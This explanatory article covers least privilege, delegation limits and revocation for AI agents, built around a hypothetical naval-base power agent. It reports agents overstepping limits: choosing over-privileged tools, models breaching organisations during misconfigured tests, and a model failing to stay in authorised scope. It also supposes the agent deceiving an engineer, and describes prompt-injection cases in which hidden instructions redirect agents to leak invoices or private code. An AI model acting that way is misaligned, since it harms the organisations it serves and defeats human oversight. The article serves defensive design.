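# Least privilege, delegation limits and revocation of authority in high-stakes automated systems

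## What it means to give an automated system authority

Least privilege, delegation limits and revocation restrict what an automated system can do on behalf of the people who run it. Least privilege means that a system holds only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as it requires them. Delegation limits restrict how far the system may pass its powers on to other systems. Revocation means withdrawing powers already granted. Computer scientists have worked on these ideas for ordinary programs since the 1960s and 1970s, and armies and civil services have much older versions.

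AI agents have made questions about delegated authority pressing again. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. The person, office or system on whose behalf it acts is its principal. A relay that cuts the current when a line overheats does one thing under one condition, so an engineer can describe everything it will do in advance. An agent works out its steps as it goes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that two routes to the same goal may open different records and cause different effects. A principal who approves the goal has therefore not necessarily approved the route.

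### Authority, permission and reach

Authority is the right to decide or act, conferred by a person or office entitled to confer it. Permission, which engineers also call privilege, is what the technical system lets an agent do directly. Reach is every effect the agent can bring about, directly or through other agents and people. People tend not to distinguish the three in ordinary speech, and most of the time they roughly coincide, but problems arise when they differ.

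Permission can exist without authority. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat agent that many companies had connected to their customer records at the software firm Salesforce. A token is a kind of credential, the digital proof that a program presents to use a permission. *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, by Kovalsky, who works for a security vendor, reports that the attackers used these tokens to copy data from more than 700 organisations. Nobody with the right to grant access had granted it to the attackers, but the tokens worked because they were genuine. Permission can also outlast authority without any theft. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose owners tested and approved it on certain assumptions about the market. A severe disruption can invalidate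 those assumptions overnight, but the agent's credentials will keep working.

Authority without permission looks less harmful. Suppose an official who is entitled to correct addresses in a benefits register tells an agent to correct one. The agent now has the authority to make the change, but the register rejects it because the agent's account is read-only. This does no direct harm, but someone now has to widen the account's access. Kovalsky notes that broad access is quicker to configure than narrow access, and that nobody revisits it once the agent is working. Much excess permission probably begins as an attempt to fix this kind of mismatch.

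An automated system's reach can go beyond its own permissions. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* gives the standard illustration, with two programs called Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read the system's password file and to send Bob messages. Bob has no permission to read the file, but can read its contents if Alice sends copies. Karp (2026), in an exchange on a computer-security mailing list, gives a plainer example of a program with permission to call a service that updates a database in response. The program can therefore change the database without direct access to it.

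This last notion is reach, though Karp, and Miller and Shapiro, call it "authority", and much of the computer-security literature follows them. Here, "authority" means a right that somebody confers, as it does for lawyers and officers.

Reach is also the hardest of these to establish. An administrator can read an agent's permissions off a list, but has to infer its reach. Miller and Shapiro do this with a graph that has a point for every program and object and an arrow wherever one has direct access to another. If no path of arrows joins Bob and the file, Bob cannot affect or learn of it by any route the system's rules allow. If a path does exist, he may be able to, depending on what the programs along the way do with the messages they receive. Knowing how those programs behave tightens the bound, because a path through Alice can be ruled out if her code never forwards the file. *Permission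 and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both notions and of the bounds on them.

### An agent at a naval base

In a hypothetical naval base, the commander has put an AI agent in charge of the electricity. The base's buildings are connected to its power supplies by forty circuit breakers, which are switches that can disconnect a line while current is flowing. Power normally comes from the public grid. If the grid fails, protective relays automatically open the two grid breakers, and four 1-megawatt (MW) diesel generators have to power the base.

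| Connection | Breakers | Power | Who has authority to switch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 4 | draws 1 MW | duty engineer |
| Radar | 6 | draws 1 MW | duty engineer |
| Barracks | 24 | draw 3 MW | agent |
| Generators | 4 | supply up to 4 MW | agent |
| Public grid | 2 | supplies the full 5 MW | duty engineer |

The base draws 5 MW and the generators supply 4, so in an outage the agent has to shed at least 1 MW. If the 24 barracks breakers carry equal loads of 0.125 MW each, shedding 1 MW means opening 8 of them. At full output, each of the four generators burns 250 litres of diesel an hour, so together they empty the 72,000-litre tank in 72 hours. A fuel delivery takes 24 hours to arrive. The hospital's batteries last ten minutes, but the radar has no batteries and shuts down as soon as it loses power.

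The commander is the agent's principal. The standing instructions are to keep the hospital and the radar supplied at all times, to keep the barracks supplied as far as possible, and to spend no more on fuel than that requires. A written order gives the agent authority over the barracks and generator breakers, over starting and stopping the generators, and over fuel orders of up to 24,000 litres a day, the amount the four generators burn at full output. A duty engineer in the control room keeps authority over everything else. The agent can message the engineer and hand parts of its work, such as comparing fuel prices, to other agents.

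Suppose the installers gave the agent one credential that operates all 40 breakers. The agent has authority over only 24 + 4 = 28 of them, so it can switch 12 breakers it has no right to switch, including all those of the hospital and the radar.

The installers can correct that by issuing a credential that works only on the 28, but the agent can still black out the hospital. If it leaves all the barracks connected during an outage, 5 MW of demand falls on 4 MW of generators, the generators' own protection disconnects them, and the hospital is left with ten minutes of battery power. The agent would have caused this through a bad decision about barracks breakers it was authorized to control, without sending any command to a hospital breaker. It could also write to the duty engineer that the hospital line needs opening for an urgent repair, and the engineer might believe it.

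A graph of software permissions would miss the overload. Miller and Shapiro separate the computing system from the external world, with devices on the boundary, and trace causes only within the computing system. At the base, the path to the hospital runs through copper wiring in the external world. To show this agent's reach, the graph must also include the electrical connections and the staff.

Control problems can arise even with fairly limited systems if people connect them to consequential decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point, though the paper is mostly about much larger dangers.

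### How the agent comes to act

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Text alone cannot operate a breaker, so a chain of other parts connects the model to the switch room, and it helps to follow one action along that chain.

When the grid fails, the software that runs the agent, often called a harness, assembles an input for the model from the standing instructions, the latest meter readings, and a list of the tools it may call, each with a short description. The model produces a request to open barracks breaker 17. The request has no effect outside the computer until the harness reads it and calls the breaker tool, an ordinary program that attaches the agent's credential and sends a command over the base's network. A controller in the switch room, a small computer attached to the breaker, checks the credential and opens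 the contacts. A sensor reports the new state, the harness adds the report to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats. When the agent buys diesel, the steps are the same except that the last one changes a line in the supplier's order book, and the supplier eventually sends a tanker.

People can place a limit at any of these points, and the limits differ a great deal in strength.

Training the model can make dangerous requests rarer. It gives no guarantee about the next one.

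Written instructions are easy to change and can express almost anything, including "never disconnect the hospital", but they only influence the model and do not constrain anything later in the chain. Zhou and Zhang stress that information an agent picks up during its work may properly influence a decision but cannot authorise one. But the model receives such information, for example a supplier's email mentioning maintenance on a hospital line, through the same channel as the commander's instructions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports, from interviews and a survey, that software practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it, as well as whether it is allowed. It recommends that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for.

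Limits on tools are firmer. If the harness offers no tool for hospital breakers, or offers a breaker tool that accepts only the numbers of the 24 barracks breakers, a request to disconnect the hospital will fail, at least through those tools. A restriction can also apply to part of a tool or dataset. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives the example of read-only access to particular rows.

A credential can give a program more access than its task requires. Miller and Shapiro compare two commands that copy a file on a Unix computer. One receives the names of two files and opens them itself, so it must hold all the user's access to files, since the user might name any of them. The other produces the same result but receives the two files already open and needs no other access. Designers can go further and keep the credential away from the agent altogether, so that a model that has been tricked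 cannot give it away. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which a custodian program holds the credential, compares each request with what the user approved, and carries out the operation itself if the two match.

The last place for a check is the device or record itself. The controller on a hospital breaker could require a person to turn a key in the switch room, regardless of any command sent over the network. Shajari argues for checks there because conditions can change after an order is approved but before it takes effect. The agent's limits may shrink while the order waits in a queue, and only a check at the point where the order takes effect will catch the change.

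A check at the device covers every route to that device, including routes the designers of the harness never thought of. But the controller on breaker 17 receives only a command to open or close, so it cannot judge whether the reason for it is sensible. The reasons are all at the other end of the chain, in the instructions and the model's working, where limits are weakest. Checks on single breakers also cannot prevent the overload, because each barracks breaker is harmless on its own. Preventing it requires a rule about the total load, enforced by something that can measure that load.

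### What governments and companies are handing over

On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the largest new institution in this area, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer that will build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. The United States already has 11 combatant commands, and the last new one was Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the new command will have "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the Army or Navy. Three months earlier the Pentagon had put its drone programmes under a single manager. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* includes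 software for autonomy, AI and swarming in that manager's portfolio, along with underwater vessels and ground vehicles.

The timetable comes from a memo of 30 November obtained by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. It sets initial operation for 1 October 2027 at the latest and the nomination of a commander for 7 January. A new unified command needs a statute. If Congress does not pass one, the memo's two signatories wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". "Available" limits this to powers the secretary already holds. These are also powers for officials to exercise, over procurement and careers among other things. Establishing a four-star headquarters does not settle how much any particular drone may decide for itself, which is a separate grant of authority.

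The change is more scattered in civilian infrastructure. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is becoming essential to running the US energy grid, transport and communications, and that people will have fewer chances to intervene in real time as it displaces human labour. Cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance likewise describe agents as increasingly at work in infrastructure and defence, in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). It is harder to say how many of those agents can operate equipment. Officials said in November that an Argonne National Laboratory model had, in demonstrations, run grid computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). A model of that kind advises people and does not operate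 breakers. The industrial agents that Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced on 21 October come closer to direct control. Their makers intend them to "recommend or initiate corrective actions", with energy optimisation among the first uses, but also promise to keep staff in control of critical decisions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. An agent can recommend an action if it can read the meters, but to initiate one it needs a credential that the breaker will accept.

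In October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their bounds (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Incident response begins after something has gone wrong, but the commander of the invented base must make some decisions before the agent is switched on: how much authority it should have, how far it may pass that authority on to other agents, and how people can take the authority back with a hospital at stake and ten minutes of battery.

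## Least privilege: granting only what the task needs

The standard wording of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their eight principles for designing computers that many people share is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted this mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. It also helps investigators, who have fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege.

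Suppose an electrician is going to rewire a barracks building at the naval base, and three of the 24 barracks breakers feed it. The agent has to open those three, confirm that the lines are dead, and close them again when the electrician has finished. The installers first issued the agent a credential for its whole role, which works on all 40 breakers on the base. A credential for this job alone would work on only the three breakers and expire when the job is over. The commander's order has not changed, so the agent still has authority over 28 breakers, but least privilege limits its permissions to the part of that authority it needs for this job.

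An agent with the role-wide credential can cut off the hospital by using one wrong breaker number, while the task credential limits the load it can cut to 3 × 0.125 = 0.375 MW, all of it at the barracks. With the task credential, the agent can still kill the electrician by closing a breaker too early. The smallest grant that lets an agent do a job also lets it do that job badly, so the agent also needs other safeguards.

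### The companion principles

Least privilege depends on three other principles from the 1975 list: fail-safe defaults, complete mediation and separation of privilege.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses every request unless a rule permits it. Suppose the installers had instead listed the breakers the agent must not touch, and electricians later added a 41st breaker for a new hospital wing. If nobody updated the list, the agent could switch off the wing. With a list of permitted breakers, the same oversight would leave the agent unable to touch the new breaker. Saltzer and Schroeder favor refusal as the default because people soon notice a mistaken refusal, which stops legitimate work, while a mistaken permission can go unnoticed for years. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders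 cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about stored information, where wrongly refusing access is usually safer than wrongly granting it. That may not hold for electricity, because the hospital can lose power if the breaker controllers reject a command to shed load during an outage.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted shortcuts that remember the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind it may have changed. The Five Eyes cyber-security agencies describe the modern form of this problem in their May 2026 guidance, which ASD's ACSC published in Australia as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In one of its invented scenarios, a customer-support agent gets broad access at start-up and keeps relying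 on stored approvals. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can then reach account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for deciding on access at each tool call rather than granting broad trust in advance. At the base, this means the controllers check every command, and the agent's credential fails on the first command after the job ends.

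Separation of privilege requires two keys for one lock. If different people hold them, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are bank deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. The same principle can protect the electrician, who hangs a personal padlock on each open breaker. The line then stays dead until the electrician removes the padlock and the agent sends a command to close. A second key held by the duty engineer could protect the hospital lines, provided the engineer checks the reason for each request instead of simply approving it.

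### Why the check belongs outside the model

Another principle on the 1975 list gives a reason to doubt that a well-trained model could do this checking itself. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple because errors that allow unwanted access do not show up in ordinary use, so people have to find them by inspecting the software line by line. An engineer can do this for a program that compares a breaker number with a list of three, but nobody can do it for a large language model.

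Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, writes that older systems trusted each program to look after its own credentials and pass on only part of them. An agent built on a language model should not be trusted to do this, since an attacker may deceive it or its own goals may be wrong. Noyan therefore has separate components decide which credentials the agent receives, so that it cannot misuse the others, however it reasons.

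Experiments on tool choice give some idea of how far models limit themselves to the privileges a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 scenarios, each with one task and six simulated tools. All six tools could complete the task, but three had more power than it needed. In one scenario, the agent has to change the name of an employee's manager, either through the ordinary personnel system or by writing directly to the database, which skips the system's checks. The researchers made the ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and counted a case against the agent if it used a more powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

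Six of the eleven agents did this in more than 30% of cases. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Failures made the behaviour much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at once in 5 cases, but did so in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 more after trying two. Infrastructure tasks produced some of the highest rates. This is worrying for the naval base, because many things fail in quick succession in a power cut. A second benchmark, *FORTIS* (2026), also found excess privilege under ordinary conditions, with no attacker. For example, models picked a tool that acts on many resources when they could have used a single-resource tool several times.

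Training reduced over-privileged choices only when it targeted them directly. When Yang and colleagues used a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful-behaviour score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training on privilege itself greatly improved Qwen3-8B, but the model still made over-privileged choices 27% of the time.

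Telling the model how powerful each tool is also helps a little. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and gave each tool a label, such as "administer, cost 9/10", that nothing enforced. On Qwen3.5-397B, the labels halved the premature use of powerful tools, from 38.4% of cases to 19.1%. But the share of cases in which the model used a powerful tool at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. In many cases the model tried each ordinary tool once before turning to a powerful one, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Labels combined with an instruction to prefer low privilege reduced that share to 39.3%. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that visible labels take little effort to add and can complement enforcement but not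 replace it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a powerful tool, but with no added instruction or labels it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, mostly because it stopped and reported failure after three temporary errors. Stopping is good behaviour in a personnel office, but during a power cut it would leave the load on the generators.

These are simulations, and the stronger models released since may well do better on the same test. But stronger models can still exceed their limits. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was newer than any model in the experiments. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is a more serious fault than picking the strongest of several permitted tools.

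Checks outside the model can also fail if people set them up wrongly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Fail-safe defaults would help. If a test network has no outside connections until someone adds one, most configuration mistakes will stop the test from running.

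### Five levels of narrowing

Designers can narrow an agent's permissions at five levels, all outside the model. Here is how the role-wide grant compares with a grant for the rewiring job.

| Level | Role-wide grant | Grant for the rewiring job |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent sees | breakers, generators, fuel orders, meters, messages | breakers, line meters, messages to the duty engineer |
| Whether this step needs the tool | any tool at any time | breaker commands only at the start and end of the job |
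| Arguments allowed | any of 40 breakers | 3 breakers |
| Data returned | readings from the whole base | "live" or "dead" for 3 lines |
| What a sub-agent receives | a copy of the agent's credential | nothing that works on a breaker |

Hiding tools removes the choice that went wrong in the experiments, where all six tools were visible. It is a coarse measure, though, because the agent needs the breaker tool to do this job.

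In this example, the limit on arguments accounts for most of the reduction in the agent's authority, cutting the number of breakers it can operate from 40 to 3. But it does not protect the electrician, whose life depends on those same three breakers. The restriction by step does help, because the agent has no reason to send any breaker command between opening the breakers and closing them, so the controllers can refuse all such commands until the electrician signs off.

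The limit on returned data protects secrets. Readings from the whole base would include the radar's power consumption, which might show an outsider when the radar is running. The agent needs only to check whether three lines are dead. The last row of the table covers helpers, such as an agent that compares fuel prices. That agent needs access to the suppliers' price lists but not to any breakers. This follows attenuation, the rule that authority can only stay the same or shrink as it passes from one holder to the next.

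Software for such checks already exists. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes Progent, a system that uses a fixed procedure to check every call against rules about tool names and arguments. The guarantee is real but limited, because a call can satisfy every rule even when the evidence behind it is out of date. The agent might have valid permission to close the three breakers and a genuine sign-off from the electrician, but the sign-off could be from last week's job.

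### How well task-level grants work

Least privilege requires someone to write a grant for every task. Organisations have seldom done this for their staff, because changing a person's permissions for each task takes too much time. Instead, they grant permissions by role and accept the excess, which can be very large. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held.

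An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and work out which permissions to grant, but this is hard to do accurately. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites an empirical study in which leading models, asked to infer the permissions a task required, left out some necessary ones and included others that were unused or sensitive. Making the model more cautious would not correct both errors.

Noyan's evaluation, from September 2026, measures the trade-off on 600 synthetic office tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the permissions it needs from a set of 15. Each permission counts for 3, 2 or 1 points according to its risk, so an agent that holds all 15 has 31 points of exposure. The system grants a permission only if three separate sources allow it: a fixed ceiling for the department, a small language model that predicts the task's needs from its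 description, and a set of rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and emailing outsiders.

Noyan trained the small model on 500 of the tasks and tested the system on the other 100. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the exposure. With the predictions added, the system removed 84.4%, or about 26 of the 31 points. The rules on combinations removed no further exposure, because the predictions were already so narrow that no forbidden pair came up.

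The 84.4% figure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. Of the 100 tasks, 23 lost at least one permission they required. Before running the experiments, Noyan had set two conditions for deployment. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that the task required, should average at least 0.90. No setting met both. The points are also rough. At the base, a count that treats all breakers alike would not reflect that the four hospital breakers matter far more than most of the others.

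Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of the small model. At comparable settings, Haiku withheld a needed permission on 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model, but granted nearly twice as much excess permission. Noyan prefers to err towards withholding, since a missing permission gives an attacker nothing to use. That seems right for office work, and for the rewiring job, where the agent can ask the duty engineer and wait. Load shedding cannot wait, so it may have to err towards granting.

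All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the evaluation does not show how the system would perform under attack. An attacker who can alter a task description can get a wider grant from the model that reads it. To see what protection would remain if an attacker bypassed the model, Noyan removed it and kept the ceilings and the rules on combinations. In three departments, the rules cut exposure by 11.5 to 13.6% but also blocked 6 to 31% of legitimate tasks. In the other three, they had no effect. Nearly all the blocked tasks would have used only one permission from a forbidden pair, but the rules stopped them because the department's ceiling contained both. Noyan suggests enforcing such rules when an agent tries to use the second permission, but has not tested this.

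### Permissions at a price

Permissions fixed at the start of a task cannot be adjusted when the task changes. In October 2026 Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa proposed "elastic" least privilege, under which an agent can get more permissions during a task and then loses them automatically.

The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, the most it may hold without a change of policy. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling, which forbids particular operations or combinations even if the owner wants to allow them. The agent can request permissions beyond the baseline, up to the envelope, from a separate program called the issuer. The issuer grants each permission for a limited time and, for every minute the agent holds it, deducts from a budget that slowly refills. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

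The price per minute is

cost rate = s × Σ(h × w),

where the sum runs over the extra permissions that the agent holds. Here w is the power of a permission: in the worked example, 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, so a burst of requests becomes expensive. The factor s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination already present in the session, then s = 1/(1 − φ). The example forbids combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. With one of the three present s is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the issuer refuses the third at any price.

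The worked example is a coding agent that has to repair a program in a public repository, a shared store of code. Its budget is 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute because the agent already reads comments from strangers, which count as untrusted input. Writing to a public repository adds an outside channel, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes and then both reads and writes for six more uses 93 units, because its second request raises the rate to 14. Requesting both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would use 240. The scheme shows the agent these figures to encourage it to choose the plan that uses fewer units. The labelling experiment, run partly by the same researchers, suggests that deducting units for permissions would, by itself, often only delay the use of powerful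 tools.

The budget, however, limits the agent even if it ignores prices. The agent's extra access can be measured by multiplying the power of each extra permission by the minutes the agent holds it, then adding the results. In an hour that starts with a full budget, this total cannot exceed 600 + 5 × 60 = 900, plus any credit the owner approves. This allows five write permissions for the whole hour, or fewer if the other factors raise the price. In a simulated attack, a hidden instruction made the agent collect private code and try to publish it. The ceiling blocked publication, and the budget ran out after the agent had held access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each.

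Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and have not tested the scheme on real agents. They acknowledge that the guarantees' most demanding assumption is that every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer. They add that the budget limits exposure, not harm, because a disclosure can take seconds. Opening a hospital breaker is just as quick, so the 12 breakers outside the agent's authority should also stay outside its envelope.

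### When nobody can foresee the need

The main objection to least privilege is that nobody knows in advance what a crisis will require. Suppose the grid fails while the electrician is at work. The three open breakers have already cut demand by 0.375 MW, but the remaining demand is 4.625 MW and the generators can supply only 4 MW. The agent has to open five more barracks breakers and connect the generators, and its credential for the rewiring job permits neither. A commander who foresaw this might prefer to leave the agent with permanent permission over all 28 breakers.

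ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Under that advice, the base's agent should not be running at all. But agents are already at work in infrastructure and defence. The scientists, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on AI safety priorities were less restrictive. They put least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents and called for research on confining agents to controlled environments to contain their mistakes.

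The Five Eyes agencies also advise organisations to consider solutions other than agents for repetitive tasks, which answers part of the objection. The need to shed 1 MW when the grid fails is predictable, so a relay could open the same eight barracks breakers every time, and the agent would need no permission to do it. The agent would still be useful for what is harder to plan, such as rotating the cuts between buildings or coping with a generator that does not start. With only three generators running, the base has to shed 2 MW, which means opening 16 barracks breakers.

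For those cases, the reply to the objection is a temporary emergency grant that leaves a record. In the elastic scheme's version, if an agent asks for more than its budget can support, the issuer passes the request to the owner. If the owner approves, the agent gets logged credit that it can use only for the approved permissions in that session and task, and that expires when they end.

The scheme's illustrative numbers would cause trouble at the base. If each breaker counts as a write permission at 3 units a minute and the other factors stay at 1, all 28 breakers use 84 units a minute. The issuer accepts a request only if the budget could support it for ten minutes, which would take 840 units, and a full budget holds 600. The request therefore goes to the owner, who in the worked example has up to 30 minutes to answer, while the hospital's batteries last ten. A request for 12 breakers, eight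 for the barracks and four for the generators, would go through at 36 units a minute, but it would exhaust the budget in about 19 minutes, since 600 ÷ (36 − 5) ≈ 19. If the agent asked for the breakers one at a time, the surcharge for repeated requests would exhaust the budget even sooner. Different numbers would fix this case, but the underlying difficulty would remain, because an agent dealing with an emergency makes many urgent requests for powerful permissions, and so does an agent under an attacker's control.

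Tying the emergency grant to a measurement is safer than tying it to the agent's request. When the relays show that both grid breakers are open, the issuer can extend the agent's credential to the 28 breakers at once, alert the duty engineer and start recording every command. The extension ends when the grid returns, or after a fixed time unless someone renews it. The agent has no permission over the grid breakers, so it cannot open them to cause the emergency. Parkinson and colleagues similarly argue that the explanation an owner sees when approving a request should come from facts the issuer holds, because an attacker may control the explanation the agent gives. The electrician's padlocks stay on throughout, so those three lines remain dead whatever the credential permits.

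This works only for emergencies that someone has imagined. If three generators fail to start, 1 MW remains for a hospital and a radar that together need 2 MW. The emergency grant does not let the agent choose between them, because the commander gave that authority to the duty engineer. An emergency grant can raise an agent's permissions to the limit of its authority, but anything beyond that must come from a person entitled to grant it.

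Emergency grants can also become routine. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission requests. The log helps by showing the commander how often the emergency grant takes effect. In the elastic scheme, repeated demand for a permission leads the owner to review whether the agent should hold it permanently.

An emergency grant also does nothing to prevent an overload, since it covers every breaker the agent needs to cause one.

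## Limits on sequences of actions and on irreversible ones

Suppose the grid fails at night, when the naval base's barracks draw only 0.5 MW and total demand, including the hospital and the radar, is 2.5 MW. All four generators are running, which wastes fuel, so the agent opens the breaker of generator 1. This is harmless because the other three can supply 3 MW. An hour later, generator 2 shows a high oil temperature, and the agent opens its breaker too. This would also have been harmless if generator 1 were still connected, but the two remaining generators can supply only 2 MW. They overload and their protection disconnects them, leaving the hospital with ten minutes of battery power.

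The agent had authority and permission for both commands, so a controller that checks one command at a time accepts both. Only a check that accounts for what has already happened can catch the problem.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested an agent that had to keep its disclosures within a user's consent, both individually and in total. The agent broke the rule on the total in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared its actions with the user's intent made no measurable difference, while a guard that considered its disclosures in combination eliminated the failure.

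Even a monitor that remembers a whole run can miss some violations. In Pandey and colleagues' example, a scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when its owner is free or busy, but not why. It must therefore make the same offers whenever the free and busy slots are the same. Suppose it offers Tuesday in one run, where the busy slots are all ordinary meetings, and Thursday in another, where the same slots are busy but one is a confidential interview. Together the two offers break the rule, but neither is wrong on its own, because both days are free. Since no single run can break this rule, a monitor must compare runs or accept some false alarms to detect any violations.

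Asking a person to approve each step offers limited protection. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The request looks fine because the tool and the recipient are both approved.

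The researchers gave 80 volunteers a series of requests, half of which broke the user's rules. Volunteers who saw a short description of the next action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier events approved 32.5%. Another group saw the same facts with the combined consequence stated in one place, and approved 24.2%. This last difference could be chance, so the firmer finding is that reviewers need the history. But reading it takes time, and the median decision took 33 seconds with the combined consequence on screen, compared with 16 for the short description.

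### Knight Capital

Some systems act much too fast for that kind of review. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through trades that averaged about 100 shares each. The program responsible was an order router with no AI. Knight settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, without admitting or denying the findings in the commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

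The router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. One of its old functions had counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 a technician failed to install new software on one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once turned on the old function, so on that server the setting turned it on again.

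Without its counter, that server kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, did not show the limits, and sent no automatic alerts. Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too.

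US rules already required Knight to have a working cumulative limit. Under Rule 15c3-5 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker with direct access to an exchange must reject an order if it "would exceed" a total credit or capital threshold set in advance. The broker must also reject orders of abnormal price or size and apparent duplicates. It must control the financial checks itself, so a customer cannot loosen the limit on its own trading. Staff guidance in the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) requires automated checks before the trade whenever an electronic system helps to execute it. A broker that uses several control systems has to coordinate them.

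Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule lets each broker decide how large its threshold should be. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, has found firms with unreasonable thresholds.

### An irreversibility budget

Brokers can add up their exposure in dollars. A military agent may move a sensor, send a message and release a weapon on the same mission, and these have no common unit. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes to create one. Each action *a* gets an irreversibility score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The score depends on whether people can reverse the action, how much it affects and how quickly they would have to reverse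 it. The total after *t* actions is

C(*t*) = ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*a*ₜ).

The commander sets a cap, called the irreversibility budget. When the total reaches the cap, the agent must pause until a person renews its authority. The agent must also show the commander its planned actions and their projected scores, so that the commander can step in before then.

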